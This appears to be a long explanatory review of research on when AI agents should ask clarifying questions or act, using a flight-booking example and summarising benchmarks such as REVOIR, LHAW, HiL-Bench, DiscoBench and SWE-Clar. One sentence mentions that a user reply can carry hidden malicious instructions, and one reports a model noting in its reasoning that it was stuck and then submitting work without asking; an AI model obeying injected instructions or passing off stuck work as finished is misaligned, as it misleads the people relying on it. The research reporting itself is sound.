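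The seat question has no value, even though its answer provides a full bit of information. The multiple-choice question has a value of 0.42, which is the upper limit. The agent should prefer it to the price question unless reading the options adds at least 0.16 to the burden on the user.

If the agent's probabilities are right, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer and book flight A anyway. The value is zero when no answer would change the booking, for example when flight D suits everyone.

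An agent that scores one question at a time can stop asking too soon. If the user answers "no" to the price question, asking about the noon deadline would raise the expected value from 0.68 to 1.0. An agent that plans for both questions needs the second one half the time, so it expects 1 − 1.5c, where c is the penalty for each question. This is better than the 0.58 expected from booking flight A without asking whenever c is below 0.28, while the price question alone is worthwhile only when c is below 0.26. If c is 0.27, an agent that looks one question ahead would book flight A, although planning for both questions is slightly better.

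### When the user can correct a mistake

So far the booking has been final. Now suppose that a user who gets the wrong flight corrects the agent. The correction reveals the user's type, and the agent rebooks. The user always ends up with the best flight, but each correction carries a penalty k for the annoyance and any cancellation fee.

If the agent books flight A straight away, half of all users have to correct it, so acting first is worth 1 − 0.5k. If it asks about price first, it books A after a yes and B after a no. Only the 20% of users who need a refundable ticket then have to correct it, so asking first is worth 1 − c − 0.2k. Asking wins if

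$$1 - c - 0.2k > 1 - 0.5k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c < 0.3k$$

With a cost of 0.1 for the question, the result depends on how expensive corrections are.

| Cost of a correction (k) | Act first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The agent should act if the airline allows free changes and ask if the ticket is hard to cancel, even if it is equally unsure what the user wants in both cases. When k is 1, it should also ask a second question after a "no", which brings the expected value to 0.85.

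At k = 1, a sensible user might keep the wrong flight, because correcting it uses up the whole value of the right one. If users can do this, acting first is worth 0.58 and asking first is worth 0.74, so the agent should still ask. A more serious problem is that users must notice a mistake before they can correct it. A traveller will probably see the wrong arrival time on a ticket, but a mistake in a well-sourced research report is easier to miss.

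### REVOIR

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, from September 2026, introduces REVOIR, an agent that makes this comparison between asking and acting. The paper treats the conversation as an assistance game, a type of model that dates back to 2016 work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The user and the agent receive the same reward, but only the user knows the intent that determines it. The reward is the value of the final result minus the burden on the user, such as reading questions, writing answers and receiving a wrong action. Because the reward is shared, the agent's best strategy is to find out what the user wants whenever the benefit outweighs this burden.

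Most earlier work on clarification assumed that the conversation ends when the agent acts. In this version of the game, the user can instead decide when it ends, by accepting the result or correcting it.

Once the developer has fixed a model of how the user behaves, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a problem in which an agent acts step by step without seeing everything that determines the outcome. Here it can't see the user's intent. Exact solutions are impractical when intents and actions can be any text, so REVOIR looks one exchange ahead. When the task is to answer a question, each turn works as follows:

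1. A language model writes five hypotheses about the user's intent. It can keep some from the previous turn and drop others.
2. The model scores how well each hypothesis fits the conversation, from 0 to 10, and the software turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
3. The model writes five candidate clarifying questions.
4. For each question, the model imagines the reply of a user with each of the five intents. After each reply it revises the belief, drafts an answer to the original request and scores how well the draft serves the possible intents.
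5. The software averages these scores and subtracts the cost of the question and the reply. The best result is the value of asking.
6. The model drafts an answer from its current belief and scores it in the same way. If the user can make corrections, the software adds the value it expects from a second attempt, minus the cost of the correction.
7. REVOIR asks the best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it gives the answer.

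This means the model simulates 25 exchanges before each question. The weights come from scores the model writes out rather than from its token probabilities, which often change with irrelevant details such as typos and text length.

The penalty for a message depends on the user's budget, which is the number of words they are willing to read or write per message. A message within the budget has no penalty, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget. With a reading budget of 100 words, a 150-word question has a penalty of 0.5. This discourages long questions, but ten short ones would have no penalty, although most people would find them annoying.

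REVOIR also uses one minus the largest weight as a rough estimate of how often users will correct it. For the flight agent's starting belief, this gives 0.5, which happens to be right for flight A. But the estimate depends on the belief and not on the action, so it would still be 0.5 if the agent booked flight D, which no user would want to change.

### How well REVOIR works

The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of possible intents. A simulated user had one of these intents, and a language model graded the agent's final answer from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave better answers than ReAct agents, which reason before they act. Two other methods kept the same kind of belief but asked questions to reduce uncertainty. Their answers were nearly as good as REVOIR's, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

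The paper's most detailed figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In these tests, the conversation ended when the agent answered.

| | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Ask until entropy is low enough | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Information gain, smallest word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
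| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Best of 20 ReAct samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| ReAct with the right answer supplied | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's main advantage is that it needs fewer questions. With the smallest budget, it did about as well as ReAct while asking half as many questions. The version that used information gain instead of value kept asking after its answers had stopped improving. Sampling ReAct 20 times and picking the best result beat REVOIR but took more computation.

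When users could correct an answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on corrections instead. Its total number of clarifications (questions plus corrections) also fell, to between two and four per conversation, with correctness of 0.56 to 0.57. Every other method needed more clarifications than before. The information-gain version had slightly higher correctness than REVOIR, at 0.58, but needed 6.9 clarifications, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR. The method that asks until entropy is low enough needed 12.

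More reasoning did not make ordinary agents better at deciding when to ask. The researchers ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it responds. Above the "low" setting, the agent asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of to check whether they have understood the question.

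REVOIR's largest improvement was on the ADAPT benchmark, where an agent does simulated cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56.0% for new users. A policy that other researchers had fine-tuned for the benchmark satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

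Better decisions about when to ask can't explain all of this, because REVOIR also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. It must have made better use of what it learned. The example profiles helped too. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% and 49.5% of preferences, about the same as the agent that always asked, but with one eleventh of the questions. All these agents used Llama 3.1 70B, another model from 2024, so the results may not carry over to current models.

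REVOIR can't yet mix questions with actions freely. In the cooking tests, it had to ask all its questions before making a plan, so it couldn't look in the fridge and then ask about the milk. Because it looks only one exchange ahead, it would also miss the value of a preparatory question like "Which conference?"

Language models played the users in all the test conversations. People checked some of the conversations on CondAmbigQA and agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also did well when the simulated user was inattentive. But REVOIR predicts what users will say by having a language model play them, just as the test did, so its predictions may be less accurate for real people.

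### Fixed confidence thresholds

A simpler rule is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90%. Suppose the agent's best action is right with probability p, the right action is worth V more than a wrong one, and a question costing c would reveal which action is right. Asking gains (1 − p)V on average, so it pays if

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{V}$$

How sure an agent should be before it acts without asking depends on how much worse a mistake would be than a question. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If a mistake is 200 times as bad, it should ask whenever it is less than 99.5% sure.

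*Value of Information*, a January 2026 paper by Dong and colleagues, tests a method that accounts for these stakes. The model assigns a probability to each possible intent, predicts the answers to several closed questions, and re-estimates the probabilities after each predicted answer. Software then calculates each question's value and ends the conversation when no question is valuable enough to justify asking it.

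One test combined two guessing games with different stakes. Identifying one of 100 animals was worth 1, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a patient's chat with a doctor was worth 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both games, and the agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a threshold would have stopped it. The researchers also used the flight game from Lin and colleagues' study and the WebShop simulation with details removed from the requests.

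The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. The scores below are for Gemini on the combined guessing games, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Score of the new method |
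|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best alternative changed as the penalty for each question rose, so a developer who relied on a threshold would have to keep adjusting it. But the new method lost at the two highest penalties. An agent that never asked would have scored zero, so a negative score means that the penalties outweighed the benefit of asking. Accurate probabilities would have prevented this on average, and the model probably overestimated how much it would learn. Its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, which is worrying because the stakes were higher for the diagnoses.

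The researchers call their method parameter-free, but someone still has to set the penalty for asking a question and the value of each outcome. These numbers are easier to justify than a confidence threshold, since a company can find out what a cancelled ticket costs and ask users how much they mind being interrupted. The method also applies the same penalty to every question, although a fifth interruption is probably more annoying than the first. The value of an answer also changes during a long task, because the agent may already have done work that the answer would have changed.

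### How early current models commit

Without a rule of this kind, models often start work before they know what the task is. Dai, He and colleagues (2026) study this problem separately from the models' ability to do the task in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*. In their version of the POMDP, the hidden state includes the full task and how much of it the user has made clear. The agent sees only the conversation, and at each turn it replies and decides whether to start work.

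Dai and colleagues tested 14 models on tasks from three existing benchmarks, which cover online shopping, professional work and command-line computing. A simulated user started with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" for a toy excavator. After each turn, the researchers showed the model 15 possible tasks in a separate conversation and had it rank them. When the models committed to a task, they ranked the right one first 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computing. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

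Each model tended to commit after a similar number of turns, whatever the subject. GPT-5.4 usually took one or two, and the Gemini and Claude models took about four to six. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, took six to nine but found the right product only 16% of the time, so longer conversations don't help much if the questions are poor. All the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, but the REVOIR results suggest that more reasoning might not have made them ask more questions.

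Whether GPT-5.4 commits too early depends partly on how useful a near miss is to the user. Dai and colleagues also calculated a score that rewards ranking the right task highly, even if it isn't first, and subtracts 0.02 per turn. GPT-5.4 scored 0.71 on shopping, above the average of 0.64, although it put the exact product first only 13% of the time. That would be fine for a user who wants any decent toy, but not for one who wants a particular toy excavator.

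In a separate and easier shopping test, where the simulated user's first request was more specific, 50 people took the agent's place. They identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model, GLM-5.1, and about 25% for the typical model. The test used only five products, so people's lead over the best model could be due to chance, but their lead over the typical model is probably real.

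Dai and colleagues then gave the models transcripts of the human conversations and had them guess the product. The typical model's accuracy rose to 49.5%, about the same as the people's. The models could therefore work out what the user wanted from a good conversation, but they were bad at conducting one themselves.

### The case for acting first

People often act on an unclear instruction and fix the result afterwards. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, examined 100 conversations from the block-building game Minecraft, in which an "architect" who could see the target structure told a "builder" what to do. When a phrase such as "the previous one" could refer to more than one thing, the builders hardly ever asked which was meant. They placed the blocks and then checked with a question such as "like that?"

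Acting without asking makes sense when mistakes are easy to fix, as they are when the builder can remove a block in a moment. It also saves the architect from describing everything exactly. But some mistakes required extensive changes, as when a builder told to put "the same thing on the other side" guessed wrong. Given the same conversation, a language model asked whether to mirror the blocks. Madge and colleagues didn't measure whether such questions would have saved time overall, so the study shows how people behave but not that their strategy is the best one.

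Most of the builders' questions were about details of the task that the architect had left out, such as a block's colour or direction. The builders also interrupted to check their guesses about a pattern, asking, for example, "Are we repeating the structure?" The models asked more about ambiguous phrases and less about the task than the builders, and none of them checked by asking "like that?" An agent could adopt this check by making a change that is easy to undo, showing the result and inviting a correction.

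Reasoning seems to have led to more questions in this study, the opposite of its effect in the REVOIR tests. Llama 2, a model from 2023, asked 276 questions with an ordinary prompt, 303 when told to think step by step, and 327 when it also saw an example of such thinking. The prompts may explain the difference, because Madge and colleagues required the models to include a question if an instruction might be unclear, and the worked example ended with a question.

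When the user wants information, an agent can also answer several interpretations of the request at once. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to list up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. In one example, a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The model writes one query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. The user can then choose between them without answering a question first.

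Training rewarded the model for covering more of the valid answers to ambiguous requests and for avoiding extra answers to clear ones. On ambiguous database requests, it found 82% of the valid answers, and it found every valid answer for 74% of the requests. On ambiguous questions about a text, its answers scored 83.0 for similarity to the reference answers, compared with 75.1 for a system that asked clarifying questions. The two systems used different underlying models, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

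The model often treated clear requests as ambiguous. When questions about a text were clear, only 41% of its answers were right, because it added unnecessary interpretations. For clear database requests, the figure was 75%. A user can ignore a few extra answers, but has to read them first. In the flight example, showing all three flights has a value of 0.42, the same as asking the multiple-choice question, so it is worthwhile only if the user's effort in comparing the flights is less than that value.

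Acting first also avoids a security risk. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues found in *ASPI* (2026) that waiting for an answer can expose an agent to malicious instructions hidden in the reply.

### What AI companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both leave it largely to the model to decide whether to ask or act. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) warns that a model may misunderstand a task. For example, a user might say "clean up my desktop" and lose all their files. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

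This is close to the value-of-information rule, but the text doesn't specify how much weight to give the downsides of asking, so the model has to judge when a question is appropriate.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's general principles, Askell and Carlsmith describe helpfulness as more than naively following instructions. They want the model to care about people's deeper interests and intentions. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules often fail in situations nobody anticipated. But they also say that clear rules make the most sense when mistakes are so serious that the model's behaviour has to be predictable. By that reasoning, a developer might let a flight-booking agent use its judgment about which flights to show, but always require it to confirm with the user before buying a nonrefundable ticket.

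## Timing questions in long tasks

Booking a single flight takes only a few steps, and the agent can ask any questions just before it pays. If the user wants the whole trip to Berlin arranged, with a hotel, a train from the airport and a dinner with a client, the agent takes dozens of actions, many of which depend on earlier ones. If the agent books an evening flight and only then learns that the dinner starts at seven, it has to change the flight, the train and perhaps the hotel.

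This is a reason to ask early, but the agent can't ask everything at the start because some questions come up only after it has begun the task. For example, it has no reason to ask "Would you mind taking a taxi?" until it discovers that the cheapest flight lands after the last train. A long list of opening questions would also include some that the agent could answer itself by checking the user's calendar.

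### How much value is left

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, use a simple formula for the cost of waiting. Let d be the kind of information that is missing, such as the purpose of the trip. VOI_d(0) is the value of getting it at the start, and C_d(t) is the share of the work that depends on it and that the agent has already committed by time t. The value left at time t is then at most

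$$VOI_d(t) \le VOI_d(0)\,\big(1 - C_d(t)\big)$$

In the flight example, knowing the user's priority in advance was worth 0.42. Suppose the same figure applies to the whole trip, and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1. Once the agent has committed 40% of the work, the answer is worth at most 0.42 × 0.6 = 0.25, so the question may still be worth asking. Once it has committed 80%, the answer is worth at most 0.08, and the agent shouldn't ask. The cut-off is 1 − 0.1/0.42, or about 76%.

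What matters in this formula is commitment, not time. An agent can compare flights for an hour without committing anything, while buying a nonrefundable ticket takes one step and may commit most of the trip. (Gulati and colleagues define C as a share of the actions taken so far. Read literally, this would make the goal worthless as soon as the agent had taken one action that depended on it, so the example uses a share of the whole task.)

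The formula also assumes that the agent can't undo committed work. This is roughly true of nonrefundable tickets but not of a draft or a piece of code.

### Supplying the missing information at different points

To measure the harm from delaying a question, researchers need long tasks in which they know what information is missing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 such tasks by deleting information from tasks in three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests how agents use external tools and services, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro has agents repair real code. The deletions fall into four groups.

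| Missing information | Example | What the agent doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary." | What to summarise, and for whom |
| Constraint | "Book a reasonable flight." | The budget |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset." | Which dataset, and where it is |
| Context | "Send the report to the team." | Which team |

Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the edited tasks to see whether each deletion mattered. After some deletions the agents always failed, after others their results varied, and after others they reliably worked out the missing detail themselves.

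Gulati and colleagues ran each of 84 of these tasks in seven ways. The agent got full instructions, incomplete instructions with no help, or incomplete instructions followed by the missing information 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through the task. They calculated these points from the average number of actions the same model took with full instructions. The information arrived as a casual message from the user, beginning with words such as "By the way". The agent could not ask for it, so the experiment separates the value of the information from the agent's skill at noticing that it is missing.

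The experiment tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, plus DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas, all from late 2025. With three attempts per condition, there were just over 6,000 runs. A case is one model on one task, and the scores below are the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent got the information | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint |
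|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the full instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| At 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Number of cases | 18 | 28 | 21 | 24 | 31 |

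On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal helped much only when it was done very early. At 10% of the way through the task, it helped nearly as much as full instructions, but by 70% it made no difference. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data in a form suitable for a spreadsheet, and the models produced a different format unless someone corrected them. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard several actions and start again. The samples are small, and the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 reflects a change from 14 cases to 9.

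Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying missing inputs keeps some of its value until about halfway through a task. This makes sense, since an agent can often find the right table or folder by searching, and what it learns from the search stays useful. But on MCP-Atlas, the advantage at 30% and 50% of the way through is only 0.03, about one case out of 28. The code repair results support the conclusion better, with 0.79 when help comes at the halfway point and 0.63 with no help.

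The results don't support the abstract's further claim that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight scores at 70% and 90% were higher than the scores with no clarification. For example, constraints supplied at 90% scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for no clarification. On MCP-Atlas, late information about the goal made no difference. The clearest sign of harm is for inputs supplied at 90%, a shortfall of about two cases.

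Late answers probably do less harm in coding tasks because an agent can rewrite code. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal 90% of the way through the task still gave about two thirds of the benefit of full instructions. Under the formula, that would be impossible if most of the work were committed by then. Some repairs also took only one action with full instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes timing look less important than it is.

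The remaining results are weak evidence about timing. Agents on TheAgentCompany succeeded in at most 29% of cases even with full instructions, so better information couldn't help much. The samples for missing context contained only 5 and 12 cases. Gulati and colleagues attribute the timing patterns to the tasks rather than the models because different models' scores were correlated, but the scores would also be correlated if the same tasks were hard for every model regardless of when the information arrived.

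Success rates also don't measure how much work has to be redone. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions that the agent took before the message but not when it had full instructions. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that fit this description rose from zero when the message came at the 10% point to 22% when it came at the 90% point. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38% to 53%. Some of these actions were useful exploration, so the figures are an upper limit on wasted work.

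### When agents choose to ask

In a second experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three of the models decide when to ask. Each model ran 100 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany.

| | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | None asked | Not reported |

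The prompt warned that the task might lack critical information and told the model to ask for it, but Gemini never did. Most users would give a model less encouragement to ask.

Gulati and colleagues say the questions about missing goals came much too late, but they base this on the MCP-Atlas results. On TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded in 11% of cases when they received the goal 10% of the way through the task, and in 12% when they never received it. There is no sign that asking about the goal earlier would have helped in these sessions. The result is about a year old, and newer models may behave differently.

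When Pu and colleagues used a language model to check agents' questions for faults, it flagged bad timing in no more than 4% of the runs with questions. The most common fault it flagged was asking several things at once. This doesn't rule out a timing problem, because a model that reads one conversation may not detect that the same question would have been more useful earlier. But it suggests that developers should check the content of their agents' questions as well as their timing.

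Pu and colleagues also found large differences in how much models gained from each question. On MCP-Atlas, being able to ask questions raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points each, but GPT-5.2 asked roughly two and a half times as many.

A developer can change how many questions an agent asks by describing the user in the prompt. When the prompt described a supervisor sitting beside the agent and waiting to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When it described a busy executive, Claude asked 124. Compared with not being able to ask, Claude's average score for partial progress rose by 26 points with the supervisor and 17 with the executive. The extra 142 questions therefore added about nine points, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how busy the user really is.

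### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent can't ask early about a gap it hasn't noticed yet. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around this problem, half of them code repairs and half database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, such as missing values, vague terms or contradictory requirements. For example, one task is to count the "quick pit stops" in racing data, but "quick" is not defined. The agent may not realise this is a problem until it has searched the database for a definition and found none.

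Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the request. This is good evidence against making an agent ask all its questions before it explores. Contradictions were the easiest to spot without exploring, since both conflicting statements were often in the request.

Exploring isn't enough, however. With all the missing information supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask, it solved 39%, still the best of the four models tested. On code repairs, its score fell from 69% to 9%. Scores were low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that finds each gap 61% of the time will find all four in a typical task only about 14% of the time. But the models also made avoidable mistakes. For example, Claude sometimes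 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work without asking.

Search agents have a similar problem. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several searches to answer. Each question has one to three ambiguous points where, for instance, several films or companies may fit the description, and the agent needs a clue from a simulated user to pick the right one. A wrong choice sends all the later searches in the wrong direction.

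Tao and colleagues grouped the agents' behaviour at the ambiguous points and calculated how often the agents got past those points. The averages are for nine models from 2026.

| What the agent did | Share of ambiguous points passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed with little searching | 56.5% |
| Guessed after a lot of searching | 51.9% |

These differences compound over a long task. If the three points were independent, an agent that asked at each one would get through all of them about 81% of the time (0.934 cubed), compared with 18% for an agent that guessed with little searching.

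It is clear that asking helped, since it gave the agent the missing clue, but less clear that extra searching did any harm. The agents chose how much to search, and they may have searched most at the hardest points. The difference between the two kinds of guessing is small, and for one model it was reversed. A safer conclusion is that searching can't settle which candidate the user meant when several fit everything in the request. Tao and colleagues suggest that agents that keep searching have often noticed the competing candidates but don't ask the user about them.

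Reminding the agents to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary raised their average F1 score for detecting ambiguity from 45% to 65%, but the share of questions they answered correctly rose only from 29% to 34%. With the reminder, Claude Opus 4.7 got past more of the intermediate points but gave slightly fewer correct final answers. Agents noticed factual errors in a request more easily than descriptions that matched several things, probably because search results contradict an error but seem to confirm each possible reading of the description.

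Tao and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort improved results, whereas in the REVOIR tests it mostly led to fewer questions. The difference may be due to the search tasks, where an agent that reasons more about its search results has more chances to notice that two candidates fit.

### Asking before or during software work

Early experiments on code repair found that agents hardly ever asked questions unless prompted to. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened 500 descriptions of real software problems, removing details such as error messages, and let agents question a simulated user who had the full version. When the prompt required questions, all the models tested, most of them now outdated, solved more problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions.

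The more lasting result is that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, many of which it could have answered from the code, and learned only slightly more. When a user told it which files to change, it often searched for them again anyway, so the question used up some of the user's patience without saving the agent any work.

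Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested whether agents could tell shortened descriptions from full ones, but they counted only questions in the first three turns. An agent that read the code for ten turns and then asked a good question would have counted as failing to ask.

One remedy is to have one agent detect missing information and another write the code, as in the system described in *Ask or Assume?* (2026). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of a similar set of incomplete problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It also asked fewer questions on simple problems and more on complex ones. A single agent may be too occupied with the repair to check whether it has understood the request. Matsnev's agents may have had the opposite problem, neglecting the task while they checked the request.

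*CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach still misses many necessary questions, because the model decides whether to ask. CONTRA instead searches broadly for possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. It had the best F1 score with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison used short programming problems, so the results may not apply to long repairs. Developers can also train a separate model to write the questions, as in *Asking What Matters* (2026).

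*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic test of timing. Its 100 tasks come from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and some files. It can question a simulated client with no set limit, but must then write the software without further help. A second language model checks the client's replies against the full requirements before the agent sees them.

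GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, writing software that passed every test in 67% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 did so in 63%, and the weakest model, GLM-5.3 Flash, in 39%. Li, Wang and colleagues also ran two of the cheaper models under other conditions, including one that let the models keep asking questions while they coded.

| Tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
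| Questions allowed throughout | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

By asking questions before coding, GPT-5.6 Luna closed 62% of the gap between asking nothing and having the complete requirements, and GLM-5.3 Flash closed 52%. The agents probably stopped asking too soon. In typical conversations, the client had fully revealed only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements when the agent started work, depending on the model.

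The second row is surprising because an agent that may ask throughout could still ask everything first, so a perfect agent would do at least as well with the extra freedom. These two models evidently used it badly, perhaps by starting to code too early. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that new answers got mixed up with old assumptions and half-finished code. Consistent with this, the models also answered questions about the requirements less well when they had been allowed to ask throughout. Stronger models might do better, but nobody tested them under this condition.

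The test also favours asking first because the simulated client knows every requirement from the beginning, while real clients often don't. In the original Upwork conversations, 69% of the requirements that emerged after the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came up later, and clients may have thought of some only after seeing part of the work. A strict ban on later questions would be a mistake in real projects, even though an early round of questions uncovers most of the missing requirements.

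### A practical order

These experiments suggest a rough order for long tasks, although they test the steps separately and not as a complete procedure.

The agent should first gather what information it can without committing to anything. For the Berlin trip, it can read the user's calendar and look up flights, hotels and train times. This may answer some questions and raise others, such as the one about the taxi. The agent should stop looking when further searches keep returning the same few options and the request gives no reason to prefer one of them.

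An agent should ask about the goal before the first step that is hard to undo. If it is booking a trip, the trip's purpose affects the flight, the hotel and the arrival time, so a late answer could mean changing all three. A question about which card to charge affects only the payment and can wait until then. The agent should skip either question if the answer wouldn't change what it does or isn't worth the interruption.

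Grouping related questions reduces interruptions. The agent instructions in *SWE-Clar* recommend one topic per message, allow closely related questions together, and advise against opening with a general questionnaire. The agent could ask about the purpose of the trip and the latest acceptable arrival time in one message. Adding luggage, hotel breakfast and seat preferences would produce the kind of overloaded question that Pu and colleagues' judge flagged most often.

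Finally, the agent should keep a list of what the user has confirmed and what it has assumed, and update it after each answer, because it may misunderstand what it is told. Even when the client in SWE-Clar had fully explained a requirement, the models later described it wrongly 3 to 6% of the time and incompletely another 2 to 15%. An assumption on the list can still be wrong, as happened with Wen and colleagues' research agents. But if the agent shows the user "hand luggage only, arriving by 5 p.m., hotel near the client's office" before it pays, the user can still correct a mistake for free.

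## Learning a user's preferences by asking

Some of what an agent learns while arranging one trip will be useful for the next. "Arriving by 5 p.m." applies only to this dinner, but "hand luggage only" may be how the user always travels. If the agent stores that answer, it doesn't have to ask again, so a question can be worth asking even if the benefit to the current booking alone wouldn't justify it.

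Lasting preferences are also harder to ask about than the details of one request. A user knows what time the dinner is, but may never have thought about how much they would pay to avoid getting up at 5 a.m. Their answer may also hold only in some contexts. Someone who wants the cheapest flight for a holiday may want the fastest one when their employer is paying.

### When later tasks repay a question

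In the earlier example, asking "Is price what matters most?" raised the expected value of one booking by 0.26. If answering costs the user 0.3, the question loses 0.04, and the agent should book flight A without asking. But suppose the user will make n similar bookings and the answer holds for all of them. Asking once then gains

$$0.26\,n - 0.3$$

This is 0.22 for two bookings and 1.00 for five, so the question pays from the second booking on.

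The calculation assumes that the agent gets no other feedback. If the user corrected a wrong first ticket, the agent would know their priority by the second booking, and asking the question would prevent only the first mistake.

It also assumes that the answer stays true. Suppose the user's priority might change before the second booking, and the old answer would then be no guide to the new one. If the priority does change and the agent still relies on the old answer, it would book A after a "yes" and B after a "no", which is worth 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.535, slightly less than the 0.58 it would get if it had never asked. Over two bookings, asking is still better if the answer has more than a 28% chance of holding.

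Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, apply the same reasoning to agents that book travel, order supplies and arrange meetings for one person over a long period. They define the value of learning a missing preference m as

$$PPV(m) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \Delta U(\tau_k; m)\Big] - C(m)$$

Here ΔU(τₖ; m) is how much knowing m would improve future task k. The cost C(m) includes both the user's effort and the risk of disclosing personal information. The agent estimates this value as follows:

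1. A language model picks up to ten preferences that the agent doesn't know yet.
2. The model forecasts how often each kind of task, such as booking a flight or a restaurant, will come up.
3. Software tries out each preference on three sample tasks of each kind and measures how much the agent's choice improves.
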